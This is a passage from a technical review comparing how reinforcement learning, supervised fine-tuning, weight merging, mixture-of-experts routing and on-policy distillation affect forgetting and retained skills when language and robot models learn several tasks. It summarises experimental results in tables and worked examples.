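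Training on fresh attempts doesn't always prevent forgetting. In a simple simulation, Chen and colleagues used two bell curves, the first for old knowledge and the second for the model's existing behaviour closest to the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the second curve to the new target and left the first in place, while imitation also took probability from the first. But when the new target was further away, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too. When the model started with only one curve, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than imitation.

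### Four domains in sequence

The experiments so far add one new task to a base model. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, science, logic and code one after another, and separately on all four together. The scores are percentages of correct answers after training with LoRA.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
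|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, joint | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Supervised, sequential | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement, joint | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| Reinforcement, sequential | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

Sequential supervised fine-tuning left the model worse than the base model in every domain, while reinforcement learning improved every domain. The code scores differ by little more than their margin of error, but the differences in logic are large. Joint supervised fine-tuning improved all four domains, so training in sequence caused the decline, not contradictions between the example answers.

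One stage of fine-tuning on science alone was enough to cut the logic score from 31 to 10, while raising the science score to 43.5. Reinforcement learning on science alone raised science to 48.5 and left logic at 31. The logic specialist that Zhu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning scored 38 on logic, a gain of 7 points. The sequential model scored 43, a gain of 12 points, or about 1.7 times the specialist's gain, although each logic score has a margin of error of two to three points.

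The contrast persisted when all the weights of a 7-billion-weight model were trained. Sequential supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score on six benchmarks by 11.7 points, while sequential reinforcement learning raised it by 7.5.

### Update sizes and the shared gradient

Zhu and colleagues compared the specialists' task vectors, whose average length was 7.4 after supervised fine-tuning and about 0.03 after reinforcement learning. Cosines between the supervised specialists ranged from about 0.1 to almost 1 in absolute value, and some pairs, such as mathematics and code, pointed in opposite directions. Cosines between the reinforcement-trained specialists averaged about 0.00001, which is roughly the size typically found between two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions.

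The difference in length could explain the result almost by itself. The harm to a task the model has already learned grows with the square of how far the weights move, because of curvature. The supervised task vectors are about 250 times as long as the reinforcement-trained ones, so with the same curvature they would do about 60,000 times as much harm. The reinforcement-trained vectors are so short that it hardly matters whether they are orthogonal.

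Zhu and colleagues trace the low cosines partly to a step in the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, the model makes G attempts. The algorithm computes each attempt's advantage, A_k, by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Let s_k be the gradient of attempt k's log-probability, the direction that makes the attempt more likely. The update is the average of A_k s_k over the G attempts.

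Now write each s_k as s̄ + d_k, where s̄ is the average direction of the group and d_k is what distinguishes attempt k. The advantages add up to zero, so the shared direction cancels:

(1/G) Σ A_k s_k = (1/G) (s̄ Σ A_k + Σ A_k d_k) = (1/G) Σ A_k d_k

Suppose two successful attempts at a task have the direction (5, 1) and two failures have (5, −1). The advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the reinforcement learning update is (0, 1). Imitating the two successes gives the update (5, 1). If a second task's successes have the direction (−5, 1) and its failures (−5, −1), the two tasks' imitation updates conflict strongly, with an inner product of −24. The reinforcement learning updates are both (0, 1), so the tasks help each other.

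On-policy data explains both these results and the seemingly conflicting experiments in which models trained on their own successes, with no average subtracted, and still forgot little. A model's probabilities always add up to one, so making some attempts more likely makes others less likely. Over a very large number of the model's own attempts, s̄ is therefore zero. Subtracting the average reward only removes the shared direction that remains by chance in a small group. Answers from another source have an average direction that doesn't vanish, and imitating them moves the model in that direction.

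Zhu and colleagues also found that only about 20 per cent of the weights changed noticeably under reinforcement learning, compared with 93 per cent under supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparse updates in their own models to a 16-bit number format that rounds very small changes to zero. With 32-bit numbers the updates were no longer sparse, but the models performed identically, so sparsity may not be what protects old tasks.

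### Limits of divergence as a predictor

Chen and colleagues tested how well divergence from the base model predicts forgetting. A reliable predictor would let a developer monitor divergence during training and stop before old abilities suffered. In their two smallest models, the correlation was 0.52, which means divergence accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found 71 per cent, but with a more flexible curve. Reinforcement learning had both lower divergence and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but among the supervised runs, larger divergence often came with less forgetting. A single correlation across all three tasks is also a crude test, because divergences were many times larger on arithmetic puzzles than on the other two tasks.

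In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training on science questions. They searched for its circuit, the set of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) on which its answers depended. The base model's circuit had 297 heads. After two passes through the training data, 59.0 per cent of those heads were still in the circuit of the model trained with supervised learning, compared with 72.5 per cent for the model trained with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-trained model also kept more of its old abilities, even though its outputs had diverged further from the base model's.

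This counts against divergence as a complete explanation but doesn't directly refute it, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' rule uses divergence on the new task. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model instead of the base model. They used chemistry questions to find the circuits, so the surviving heads aren't necessarily the ones that old abilities need.

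### Robots that learn in sequence

Robot control is a harder test because a robot model has to learn many tasks in a row. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The model learned simulated tasks one at a time by reinforcement learning with LoRA adapters. The researchers then removed one component of the method at a time.

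| Version | Final success on trained tasks (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, reinforcement learning, adapters | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead | 29.9 | 78.7 |
| All weights trained instead of adapters | 7.3 | 40.9 |
| Small model with 12 million weights | 13.1 | 11.4 |

Forgetting here means the average drop in a task's score from its level just after the model learned that task. The small model's forgetting looks mild only because the model learned so little. Its average success rate fell from about 67 per cent before training to 13 per cent afterwards.

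In these experiments, reinforcement learning prevented forgetting only when the model was large and adapters limited how it changed. The adapters' low rank doesn't explain why they helped, since adapters of rank 512 changed the weights in about as many independent directions as full training did, yet forgetting was still only 0.6 points. But full training changed the weights about ten times as much, and unevenly across layers, so a lower learning rate might have prevented some of the damage. Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights of their language models by reinforcement learning and saw no such collapse.

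To explain the effect of model size, Hu and colleagues took the weights that training on the new task would change and measured how important they were for the old tasks. They used the importance values from elastic weight consolidation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. The comparison is rough because each model's scale is relative to its own most important weight, but the result fits the idea that a large model has more directions in which it can learn without disturbing what it has already learned.

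The classic remedies didn't improve on plain sequential training. Elastic weight consolidation reached only 66.1 per cent success because it held back new learning. Replay reached 80.2 per cent, and using separate weights for each task reached 79.6 per cent. Joint training did better, at 85.8 per cent, although extra practice on the weakest task closed the gap in the sequences where it was widest. Plain sequential training also caused little forgetting over a sequence of 30 tasks. However, all the tasks involved moving objects with a robot arm, so they were more alike than law and programming are.

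Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting in language models too, as Ding and colleagues found when they trained on tasks in sequence. Forgetting has also occurred with harder problems and other training pipelines.

### Forgetting in released models

Experiments that train a model on one task after another may exaggerate forgetting, because commercial developers mix their data and test for losses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with the earlier versions they were trained from. It checked individual questions from 12 benchmarks, because gains on some questions can hide losses on others in an average score. For example, if a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly before training, then gets 100 of those wrong and 80 others right, its score falls by only two percentage points.

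Some of those changes are due to luck, particularly in multiple-choice tests. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that a model guessed correctly before training and multiply it by the share it got wrong afterwards. With four options, by this method, about 15 of the 100 losses are due to chance. The correction is probably too small, because a model guesses on the questions it finds hard and is likely to miss those again. If it were still guessing on all of them, chance would account for about 50 losses.

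Even with the smaller correction, most forgetting was low to moderate. It was worst for questions about culture and factual knowledge, while many models improved at mathematics and logic. Within a model family, larger models generally forgot less, the opposite of what Riemer and colleagues found with their small fine-tuning sets. Some apparent forgetting was a failure to follow the answer format. Models trained heavily on code sometimes put the answer inside a program, so the test marked it wrong.

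Harmon and colleagues saw no clear difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in reasoning models. The released models they compared differ in their starting points, data and amount of training, so this result doesn't overturn the controlled experiments. One reinforcement-trained model, Intellect-2, forgot very little but also barely improved. The comparison does show that supervised fine-tuning on broad, carefully chosen data can avoid the collapse that Zhu and colleagues produced by training on one domain at a time.

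### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. In an earlier version of the work, the networks reached 89 per cent accuracy on an early task but only 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about as good as a network with no hidden layers. The researchers tested the networks on each task just after training on it, so forgetting doesn't explain the drop.

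One cause is that units stop responding. A common type of unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If training pushes the total below zero for every example, the unit's output and gradient are always zero, so further training can't revive it. Weights also tend to grow, so each training step changes them proportionally less. A collective that updates one model every day for years could have this problem even if the model never forgot anything, but the language model experiments in this section are far too short to show it.

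Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a few of the least useful units with new ones that have random incoming weights. The new units' outgoing weights start at zero, so they don't change the network's output until training adjusts those weights.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, thinks this idea can also help cure forgetting. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with him and Khurram Javed. He would combine continual backpropagation with a separate step size for each weight, which the network learns along with its task. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would change only the few that need to change.

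The model with output w + vc shows why separate step sizes are difficult to add to a finished network. If w has a tiny step size after training on A, v alone has to rise from 1 to 2 to solve B, which raises the output on A from 2 to 3. Separate step sizes work best when the network stores what it learns from different tasks in different weights, and it would have to learn to do this from the start.

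Javed says that developers would have to train a new foundation model from scratch with these algorithms. He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop them, and Sutton hopes to have them working well within a couple of years. They gave Sequoia Capital no results from a large language model, so the algorithms are still at the research stage, and they cannot yet help a collective whose copies all start from an existing model.

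## Controlled experiments: combining the weights of separately trained copies

Sequential training uses a single model, so the copies in a collective would have to train one at a time. With weight merging, they can all train at once, on separate machines and private data, and a developer combines their weights at the end. This works only if the copies' weights are aligned, which depends on the weights they started from.

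### Why copies need a shared start

Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units, each of which outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The first hidden unit reads the first input, the second reads the second input, and the network outputs the first unit's value minus the second's. Swapping the two units, along with their connections, gives a network with different weights that computes the same thing. But averaging the two networks' weights gives a network in which both hidden units read half of each input and both outgoing weights are (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so it outputs zero for every input.

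Ten hidden units can be ordered in more than 3 million ways, so two networks that start from different random weights are very unlikely to arrive at the same ordering. Yadav, Vu and colleagues recount the main experiments in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024). In 2020, Neyshabur and colleagues found that interpolating between networks with entirely separate training histories can destroy their accuracy. The same year, Frankle and colleagues found that networks that share part of their training can be connected by a straight line of equally accurate networks. This property, called linear mode connectivity, means that the loss at (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B stays low for every α from 0 to 1, where θ_A and θ_B are the two networks' weights.

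Later researchers developed ways to match up the units of separately trained networks before averaging them. Copies of one base model don't need this, because every unit starts with the same role in each copy and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Copies that periodically average their weights and continue training from the result, as in federated averaging, get a new shared starting point each time.

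In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues used linear mode connectivity to make "model soups". They fine-tuned several models with different training settings and averaged their weights, which improved accuracy and robustness. However, the models in a soup all learned the same task, so averaging them carries little risk of interference.

Linear mode connectivity guarantees less when copies have learned different tasks. Suppose the loss on mathematics questions is 1 for the mathematics specialist and 2 for the coding specialist. If the loss changes steadily along the line between them, averaging their weights gives a loss of 1.5. The loss never rises above the coding specialist's, but the merged model keeps only half of the mathematics specialist's advantage. Starting from the same weights prevents the total failure of the toy network, but merging can still dilute what each copy learned, and the copies'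 changes can still conflict.

### Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE

Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the basic merging formula, θ_base + λ(τ₁ + … + τ_N). Developers usually choose λ by testing several values on held-out questions. The same λ applies to every weight, whether the specialists' changes to it agree or conflict.

*TIES-Merging* (2023) presents a method that does. It first trims each task vector by setting the smallest changes to zero, since these are mostly noise. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes, takes the sign of the total, and averages only the changes with that sign. The next table shows two specialists' changes to three weights, where TIES trims each specialist's smallest change.

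| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A's change | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Specialist B's change | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Plain average | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

The specialists changed weight 1 in opposite directions. Averaging leaves it 0.5 away from the value each had reached. Their changes sum to +0.2, so TIES keeps A's change in full and discards B's, which leaves the weight 1.0 away from B's value. This is worthwhile if B's change was noise, but not if B's task depended on it. In a large collective, lessons that few copies learn are especially likely to be lost. If 99 copies each raise a weight by 0.01 and one copy lowers it by 0.9, the total is +0.09 and TIES discards the large change, unless trimming has already removed the small ones.

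*Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduced DARE, which randomly drops each weight change with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, about one change in ten remains and becomes ten times as large. This keeps the average value of each change the same, and because a unit adds up thousands of inputs, the random errors partly cancel. If 4,096 equal changes contribute to a unit, the typical error in their total is about 5 per cent. In the original experiments, the model's activations before and after DARE dropped 90 per cent of the changes had a cosine similarity above 0.95. Dropping changes without rescaling the rest usually gave worse results.

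With p = 0.9, two specialists' changes to the same weight both survive only 1% of the time, so few weights receive opposing changes. But on average, DARE followed by task arithmetic gives the same weights as task arithmetic alone. DARE adds noise and cannot remove a conflict that extends over many weights, so developers often combine it with the sign step from TIES.

### More copies and larger models

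Yadav and colleagues trained specialist models in eight kinds of task, such as summarisation, sentiment analysis and question answering. They started from Google's PaLM 2 models, either as pretrained or after instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on a wide range of requests. The table shows the score of the model merged by task arithmetic, divided by the specialists' scores on the same tasks.

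| Base model | 2 merged | 4 merged | 6 merged | 8 merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, pretrained | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 64 billion weights, pretrained | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 1 billion weights, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 64 billion weights, instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Larger models and instruction-tuned models lose less performance when merged. The score drops with every added pair of specialists when the base is only pretrained, but most of the loss comes between two and four specialists when the base is instruction-tuned. The choice of merging method hardly matters for the largest instruction-tuned model, where plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE with TIES all score 0.93 with eight specialists. It matters more for the largest pretrained model, where TIES scores 0.56 and averaging scores 0.67.

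These ratios compare the merged model's score with the specialists' scores, so they don't measure how much of the specialists' gain over the base model survives merging. If the base model scored 0.80 of what the specialists score, a merged score of 0.93 would mean that only 0.65 of the gain was retained. An instruction-tuned model probably does fairly well on these tasks before any specialist trains, so less of the specialists' score comes from training that merging could undo. This may explain part of its advantage.

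Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite effect of adding specialists. They trained nine specialists, in five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming, from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They then evaluated 10,866 merged models. The average loss fitted the formula

loss = L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b)

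where N is the size of the model, k is the number of specialists merged and b is a small constant. The loss fell with each added specialist, and six specialists were enough for 90 per cent of the total improvement.

The two studies measure different things. Wang, Gu and colleagues averaged their results over every choice of k specialists and tested the merged models on all nine domains, including those whose specialist was not in the merge. A single specialist covers one domain, so adding others naturally helps. Yadav and colleagues also tested their merged models on tasks that no specialist had learned, but the ratios in the table cover only the specialists' own tasks and compare each merged model with those specialists. These ratios are therefore better evidence of how much of each specialist's learning the merged model keeps.

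In the derivation of the scaling law, an equal-weight merge moves the base model by the average of k task vectors. If a developer picks the specialists at random, the variance of this average is 1/k of the variance between specialists. Because the loss is curved, this variance adds loss, which is the term that shrinks with k. As k grows, the loss approaches L∞, the loss after moving the base model by the average task vector of the whole population. Merging therefore keeps what the specialists have in common and shrinks whatever is unique to one of them to 1/k of its size. The nine specialists all trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so they may have had a lot in common. A thousand copies with unrelated jobs may have much less in common.

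The law also includes model size. With all nine specialists merged, the average loss was 0.739 for the smallest model and 0.430 for the one with 32 billion weights. Most of that difference could arise because larger models predict text better even without merging. Yadav and colleagues give stronger evidence that size reduces the damage from merging, because they compared each merged model with specialists of its own size.

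Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, merged two to ten LoRA adapters using two methods that search for good combinations. With one method, accuracy on commonsense questions rose from 64.5 per cent with two adapters to 71.1 with six, then fell to 69.9 with ten. Most other scores changed by about a point or less between four adapters and ten, so performance mostly levelled off.

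They explain this with the variance of the merged changes. If each adapter's changes have variance σ² and any two adapters have correlation ρ, averaging n of them gives

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Merging ten adapters leaves a tenth of the variance if they are uncorrelated and 55 per cent if their correlation is 0.5, which is another case of dilution. The formula describes the size of the merged change but does not directly measure accuracy. The argument also depends on adapter weights behaving like random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution.

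### Expressed interference and lost performance

In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) measured what happens inside the merged model as the number of tasks grows. Zhu trained LoRA specialists from Qwen2.5-1.5B in mathematics, code, instruction following, safety, summarisation and translation, then added two, four or six task vectors in full.

| Tasks merged | Expressed interference | Average drop in score (scale of 0 to 1) |
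|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.198 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.821 | 0.120 |

Expressed interference grew about 250-fold, while the drop in score first shrank and then grew to about twice its original size. The two columns can diverge because expressed interference isn't a measure of harm. It measures how far the merged model departs from simple addition. For two specialists, the additive prediction for each possible next word is

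score from A + score from B − score from the base model

where the scores are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. Expressed interference is the gap between the merged model's probabilities and those that this sum implies, divided by the size of the specialists' own effects.

A merged model can give a wrong answer even when the specialists' effects add exactly. Suppose the base model gives the right word a lead of 1 over the nearest wrong word. The mathematics specialist raises that lead by 2, and four other specialists each lower it by 1 on the same prompt. The merged model's lead is 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, so it chooses the wrong word, although its expressed interference is zero. A merged model can also choose the right word when the effects don't add exactly.

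Zhu then tried to repair a badly damaged merge by removing the non-additive part. The merge combined six task vectors, each scaled up by 1.5, and its code score had fallen by 0.49 on average. Subtracting the non-additive part near the model's output, at the last word of the prompt, left the code score unchanged in all three training runs. Removing it at every word, before and during the answer, still gave scores of only 0.25 to 0.39, against about 0.9 for the specialists. Scaling the task vectors down restored performance. The damage therefore came from the task vectors' own combined effects, and a developer minimising expressed interference would be working on the wrong quantity. In the same damaged setting, TIES had the best code score of four methods, 0.84, and the highest expressed interference.

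The tests could detect a collapse but not the loss of something a specialist had newly learned, because the code specialist scored 0.917, below the base model's 0.958. Retained gain can't be calculated from them.

### Tasks that merge badly

An average over tasks can also hide a complete failure on one of them. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B from a public collection in 25 random groups of eight. In two thirds of the groups, the merged model scored more than 30 per cent below the specialist adapter on at least one task. Only one group's merged model stayed within 10 per cent of the specialists on every task.

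They also merged specialists in eight standard language tests. With Qwen2.5-7B and plain averaging, accuracy on sentiment fell only from 96.0 to 94.5 per cent. On judging whether two questions mean the same thing, it fell from 88.0 to 63.2 per cent, and all five merging methods gave the same figure. A model that always answered "no" would also score 63.2 per cent, so the merged models had probably stopped distinguishing matching questions from different ones. On a small test of what pronouns refer to, accuracy fell from 78.9 to 19.7 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

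Across both sets of experiments, the task explained a large part of the variation in losses, while the merging method had no statistically significant effect. DARE still did poorly on some models. On Qwen2.5-7B, its mean loss was 62.6 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent for weight averaging.

Cao and colleagues then merged all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B specialists to find out what predicts a loss in performance. The loss correlated significantly with the distance between the two specialists' internal activations on the same inputs, for every merging method except DARE. It did not correlate significantly with the share of weights with opposite signs or with the cosine between task vectors. With only 28 pairs, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of opposite signs, but the result fits Ding and colleagues' finding that specialists which change different neurons can still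 rely on the same ones.

If two specialists' activations on an input are a distance Δ apart, any merged model's activations must be at least Δ/2 from those of one specialist, which sets a lower limit on the disturbance. The merged model may still answer correctly, because different activations can lead to the right answer. The distance may also partly reflect how much each specialist changed in training. As a practical check, Cao and colleagues replaced the worst task in one group with tasks whose activations were closer to the others'. The largest loss fell from 70.8 per cent to under 20 per cent. Removing the task that had collapsed was bound to help, so it is more informative that the replacements did not collapse too.

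### How long specialists should train

A specialist that is better at its own task can produce a worse merged model. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, trained T5-Base, a language model with 220 million weights, on seven tasks for different numbers of steps. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the specialists' average accuracy rose from 78.2 to 81.9 per cent, but the merged model's accuracy fell by 2.4 to 4.6 points with six merging methods. The exception was plain averaging, which held steady at 65.2 per cent but was consistently worse than the other methods. Image models showed a similar pattern, and the harm was greater with LoRA adapters than when all weights were trained.

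Horoi and colleagues trace the decline to difficult examples. Once a specialist gets most examples right, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the few it still gets wrong dominate later training. Many of these are odd or mislabelled, so the specialist has to memorise them. After merging, the model had mostly forgotten the hard examples but still got the easy ones right. The late training had therefore interfered with other tasks without adding much that survived the merge. A developer can avoid the trade-off by saving an early version of each copy for merging and continuing to train the copy for its own task.

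This advice may not hold for newer models. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained LoRA specialists in five domains from Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 4 billion weights. They trained each specialist for up to five times as long as it took to reach its lowest loss on held-out data. Plain averaging lost 14 to 23 points with long training. TIES did best with specialists trained well past their lowest loss, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than when it merged them at their lowest loss. In the T5 experiment, averaging was the method that tolerated long training, and TIES was one of the two that suffered most.

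Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that their larger models and higher-rank adapters explain the difference for TIES, since Horoi and colleagues noticed that a higher rank reduces the harm. That doesn't explain why averaging behaved so differently. The copies also remained fairly well connected. The rise in loss on the line between two specialists' weights grew with training but stayed below 0.35. Merging takes so little computing that a developer can save several versions of each specialist and test which ones merge best.

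One of the five specialists had trained on safety, and plain averaging diluted what it had learned. In the 4-billion-weight model, merged models made by averaging refused at most 25.5 per cent of harmful requests, and only 6 per cent after the longest training. Those made with TIES refused up to 68.5 per cent. A method that adds a specialist only if it raises accuracy did no better than averaging, perhaps because it sometimes left the safety specialist out.

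### Training specialists not to disturb each other

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't control what a specialist does with inputs from other tasks. In *Learning Not to Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) showed the effect of this with eight image specialists. The specialist for house numbers in street photographs was 97.6 per cent accurate, but its accuracy fell to 41.0 per cent when they added the other seven task vectors to it in full, without reducing its own.

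Their remedy is a short extra stage of training for each specialist before merging. It minimises

D(specialist, adapted model) on the specialist's own inputs + λ × D(base model, adapted model) on the other tasks' inputs

where D measures the difference between two models' output probabilities and λ here sets the weight of the second term. The adapted specialist keeps its skill on its own task and behaves like the base model elsewhere. After this stage, adding the other seven task vectors lowered the house-number specialist's accuracy only to 94.9 per cent. The merging step itself doesn't change, so a developer can still use TIES or any other method. With Llama and Gemma language models, the full procedure improved on the best existing methods by up to 2.9 per cent, a much smaller benefit than in the house-number test.

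The extra stage needs sample inputs from every other task, though not the correct answers. Copies that work with private documents would therefore have to share some of them. If a new task is added later, the existing specialists may need adapting again because they haven't been trained to avoid interfering with it.

The method also suppresses useful transfer. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, training on code alone also improved mathematics. The second term would remove that improvement, because it rewards the coding specialist for answering mathematics questions as the base model did. The mathematics specialist might supply the same skill, but a task without its own specialist among the merged models would have no such replacement.

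The method also cannot reconcile contradictory lessons. If two shops' customers ask about returns in the same words, both specialists receive the same inputs, and the two terms require different answers to the same question. Some overlap is hard to remove even without a contradiction. After adaptation, the specialists for house numbers and handwritten digits still affected each other's inputs, presumably because both tasks involve reading digits.

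### Specialists behind a router

A developer can avoid most of the averaging by keeping many of the specialists' weights separate. In Branch-Train-MiX, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, copies of one base model train separately on different domains. The method then combines them into a mixture-of-experts model, using the copies' feed-forward blocks as the experts in each layer. It averages the remaining weights, including those of the attention layers, so the copies still need to start from the same base model. Finally, the whole model trains on data from all the domains, which teaches the router where to send each token.

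In Branch-Train-MiX, each expert has already learned something the others haven't, unlike in the unsuccessful attempt by Cui and colleagues to add experts to an ordinary embedding model. Their experts began as identical copies of one block, so the router had no differences to use at first.

The Allen Institute for AI released FlexOlmo in 2025 for organisations that can't share their data. Each organisation trains its own expert to work with a frozen copy of the same public model, so the experts can later work together without joint training on everyone's data. Each expert also comes with its own part of the router, based on the kind of text it trained on. An organisation can later have its expert removed, which is practically impossible once what it learned has been averaged into shared weights.

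The main drawback of routing is the memory it needs. Merging leaves the model's size and speed unchanged, as Kozodoi and colleagues note, whereas a mixture of experts needs more memory and time. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights, of which 4.3 billion are in its feed-forward blocks. Storing eight specialists' versions of those blocks brings the total to about 37 billion. If each token uses two experts, about 11 billion weights are active. The model then does roughly 1.6 times the computation of the original but needs more than five times the memory. A thousand specialists would bring the total to 4.3 trillion weights, though the computation per token would barely increase.

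The router can also choose the wrong specialist, and its choice gets harder as specialists are added, because some of them will be more alike. A question about a software library's licence may need both the legal and the coding specialist. Using both for a token only adds their outputs together, and without joint training they haven't learned to solve such a problem together.

A routed model still counts as one shared model if every copy loads all of it, because every copy then has the same weights and can use any lesson. If each copy loads only the experts it needs, to save memory, the collective instead has a set of specialists with a common core. Even the complete routed model can retain gains more easily than a merged one, because each specialist adds weights. A high retained gain therefore doesn't show that a fixed number of weights could hold all the lessons. A fair comparison would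 give a jointly trained model the same total number of weights as the routed model.

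## Head-to-head comparisons of ways to consolidate specialists

Merging and routing both reuse the specialists' weights. A developer can instead use the specialists as teachers for a new student model, or train one model on every domain from the start. Researchers used to test these options on different models and benchmarks, which made the results hard to compare. In 2026 several groups compared them using the same starting model and the same specialists.

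### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) start from one model and use reinforcement learning to train a specialist in each domain. They then freeze the specialists and train a fresh copy of the starting model, the student, on prompts from all the domains. Developers have used this method for released models such as MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.

At each training step, the student answers a batch of prompts. Every prompt has a label for its domain, and the label picks the teacher, so a mathematics prompt goes to the mathematics specialist. The teacher reads the student's answer and computes, for each position in it, the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

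L = E[(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))]

Here E is the average over prompts and the student's answers, T is the number of tokens in an answer, and p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v at position t. The inner sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Researchers call it the reverse divergence because it is weighted by the student's probabilities.

Summing over a whole vocabulary takes a lot of compute, so Ma and colleagues normally use only the token that the student wrote. Its advantage is log q − log p, where q is the teacher's probability for that token and p is the student's. Suppose the student gives "multiply" and "add" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If the student wrote "multiply", the advantage is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and training makes that choice more likely, whereas "add" would have an advantage of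 log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 and become less likely.

The student therefore gets a score for every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole answer. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the student nearly matched its teachers after about 25,000 attempts at instruction following and 30,000 at software engineering. Joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 attempts in each domain to reach a similar level.

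The distillation loss doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, so the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. In *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked a student with 3 billion weights that had started as a merge of its teachers. At 170 of the 200 training steps, the student was already at least as good at mathematics as its teacher, but the loss kept pushing it to imitate the teacher because their probabilities still differed. The loss is also computed only on what the student writes. If the student tries the teacher's best method once in a thousand attempts, it will rarely get feedback on that method.

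A student model can do worse with a stronger teacher than with one more closely related to it. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model, the student's score on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) fell from 65.3 to 51.6 per cent. At the start, the larger model's probabilities were about five times as far from the student's as the specialist's were. With a variant of the loss that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, the student's mathematics score fell below 1 per cent. Copies of one base model avoid this problem because they start out identical.

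### Six ways to pool three specialists

Ma and colleagues compared their method with five others on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. The table gives the retained gain in each domain.

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
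| Task arithmetic | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| Sequential reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
| Plain averaging | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |

Distillation's lead over joint training is less certain than a score with three decimal places implies. Nearly two thirds of the lead comes from software engineering, where the distilled model solved 50.4 per cent of 500 tasks and the jointly trained model solved 48.8 per cent, a difference of eight tasks. Each model tried each task once. Second and third place depend on the averaging method. Dividing the total improvement over all five benchmarks by the specialists' total improvement gives task arithmetic 0.91 and joint training 0.89.

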